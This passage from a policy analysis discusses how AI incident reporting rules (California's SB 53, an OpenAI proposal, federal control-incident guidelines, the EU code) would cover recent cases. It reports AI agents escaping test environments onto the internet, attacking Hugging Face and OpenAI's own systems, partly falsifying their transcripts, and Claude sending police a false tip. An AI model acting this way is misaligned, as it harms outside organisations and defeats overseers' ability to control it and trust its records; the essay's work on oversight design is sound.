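The first report may contain very little. The best-known AI incident of 2026 didn't qualify, and at the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, whether serious events fell outside the definition, or whether companies didn't report them. If it lists one or two, readers may easily guess which of the few large developers was involved, so the office may have to remove most of the detail.

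A large number would also be hard to interpret, for the same reason that counts of reported data breaches are. The yearly report would be more informative if it included how long each incident took to discover, which would show whether developers were getting better at noticing what their models do.

### A wider definition

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as AI incidents, and notes that the term had no agreed definition as of July 2025. Two narrower attempts to define it followed in 2026.

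On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The Next Web reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks.

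The second attempt came from the federal government. On the day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidelines, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidelines define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break through limits set by its operator, even if those limits were only implied. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

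The definitions differ widely in what they would cover. The table applies each to cases from 2025 and 2026 and to one hypothetical theft.

| Event | State laws | OpenAI's August proposal | Federal guidelines (voluntary) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to California | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | Probably not | No | Yes | Possibly |
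| Claude sends police a false tip | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Spies use Claude to break into companies (2025) | No | No | No | Probably |
| Thieves steal a model, and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's proposal closely fits the company's own most embarrassing incident but covers little else. It would leave out the attack on OpenAI's own computers because the victim wasn't an outside organisation, even though the attack was just as strong a sign that the company had lost control. The federal guidelines would include that attack, but they exclude anything a hostile person told the model to do, such as crimes committed using a jailbreak. Hoefer explains that the task force is looking at jailbreaks and hacks separately. The EU code covers the widest range of security breaches, but the meaning of "serious" is open to argument.

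Arnold and Llerena would instead ask whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and failures of safeguards would all qualify. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. This test is vague, so they would have a regulator write detailed rules and revise them as some kinds of event become familiar. A company could then check a list instead of judging whether its model had been deceptive.

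The duty to monitor may be the most valuable part of OpenAI's proposal, because it addresses late discovery, which no change to the definition can fix. It is also the most expensive part. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state requirements, OpenAI had argued that small companies often can't absorb the costs of regulation as large ones can. This is a fair objection to compulsory monitoring, but a weaker one to reporting alone, since a short report costs little and the law covers only companies that train very large models.

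### Getting the details

A wider definition would bring in more reports, but they could still contain too little detail to be useful. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know about the Hugging Face attack: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what OpenAI had told the agents to do, what it rewarded, how long it took to notice, and whether there had been similar incidents before.

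By the end of August, OpenAI and its invited investigators had answered many of these questions, but OpenAI had decided which ones the investigators could examine. In its letter, Casar's office accuses Anthropic of refusing to give members of Congress information they had requested. California, which has sued OpenAI over the attack, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas.

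Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to decide what a report must contain. They also note that voluntary disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because a company that explains itself gives critics more material than one that stays silent. Requiring every developer to disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

The federal guidelines are more demanding than the state laws in this respect, but developers can ignore them without penalty. The guidelines ask developers to run drills, set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, preserve and analyse evidence, and verify that containment works before restarting the agents. Hoefer adds that they call for logs that agents can't tamper with, which would have helped investigators whose transcripts the agents had partly falsified.

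### Too many reports and too few readers

If near misses must be reported, developers could send an agency more reports than it can handle. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts and confirmed four serious intrusions, and OpenAI has reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep minor events in voluntary channels to avoid this overload.

But the agency doesn't need every report right away. Arnold and Llerena suggest a quick notice for incidents that need an immediate response, followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports that combine many cases without naming the company. Patterns would also show up across many near misses. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. OpenAI's agents first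 got onto the internet without permission in May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack. An agency that had received similar reports from several companies might have recognised the danger.

Trade secrets are a manageable concern for reports that go only to a government. California already exempts such reports from public records requests. The legal risk to the company is harder to address. A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawyers will tend to make such reports as short as the law allows. US aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI near misses would encourage candid reports,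 but it would be hard to justify for an attack that damaged another company.

The most serious objection may be that too few people can use the reports. California's reports go to an agency that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, although its cybersecurity centre runs the portal. Arnold and Llerena expect states to lack the expertise and resources to deal with threats to national security, and warn that if reports sit unread in a state agency, society pays for the reporting but gets little benefit. Outside auditors and the public could help examine the reports. Questions from the public in the days after OpenAI's admission helped establish what was missing from its account, but the public can't help with reports it isn't allowed to see.

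### A federal system

Federal agencies have more of the necessary expertise, and several people want Congress to act. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident reporting system, and argues that the recent incidents came from faulty test environments that companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Anthropic's four intrusions fit this explanation well, because all of them happened in tests from one outside supplier that had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The Hugging Face attack fits it less well, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, but ordinary precautions such as acting on the alert of 27 June would have helped there too.

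If Thallam is right, reports should describe the test environment in detail, because that is the part other companies can check and fix. A report that focused on the model's motives would be less useful to them.

Congress has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In December, Arnold and Amdur were still urging Congress to act decisively instead of leaving a technology so important to national security to the states (2026, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*).

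Some older proposals would need updating to cover incidents during testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation and calls for compulsory reporting of incidents that happen after a model is deployed. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions all happened during testing.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the federal government. This process could replace the reports required by California's law, because the state's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which developers can then choose to follow instead. A developer that makes this choice violates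 California law if it breaks the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on companies that opt in.
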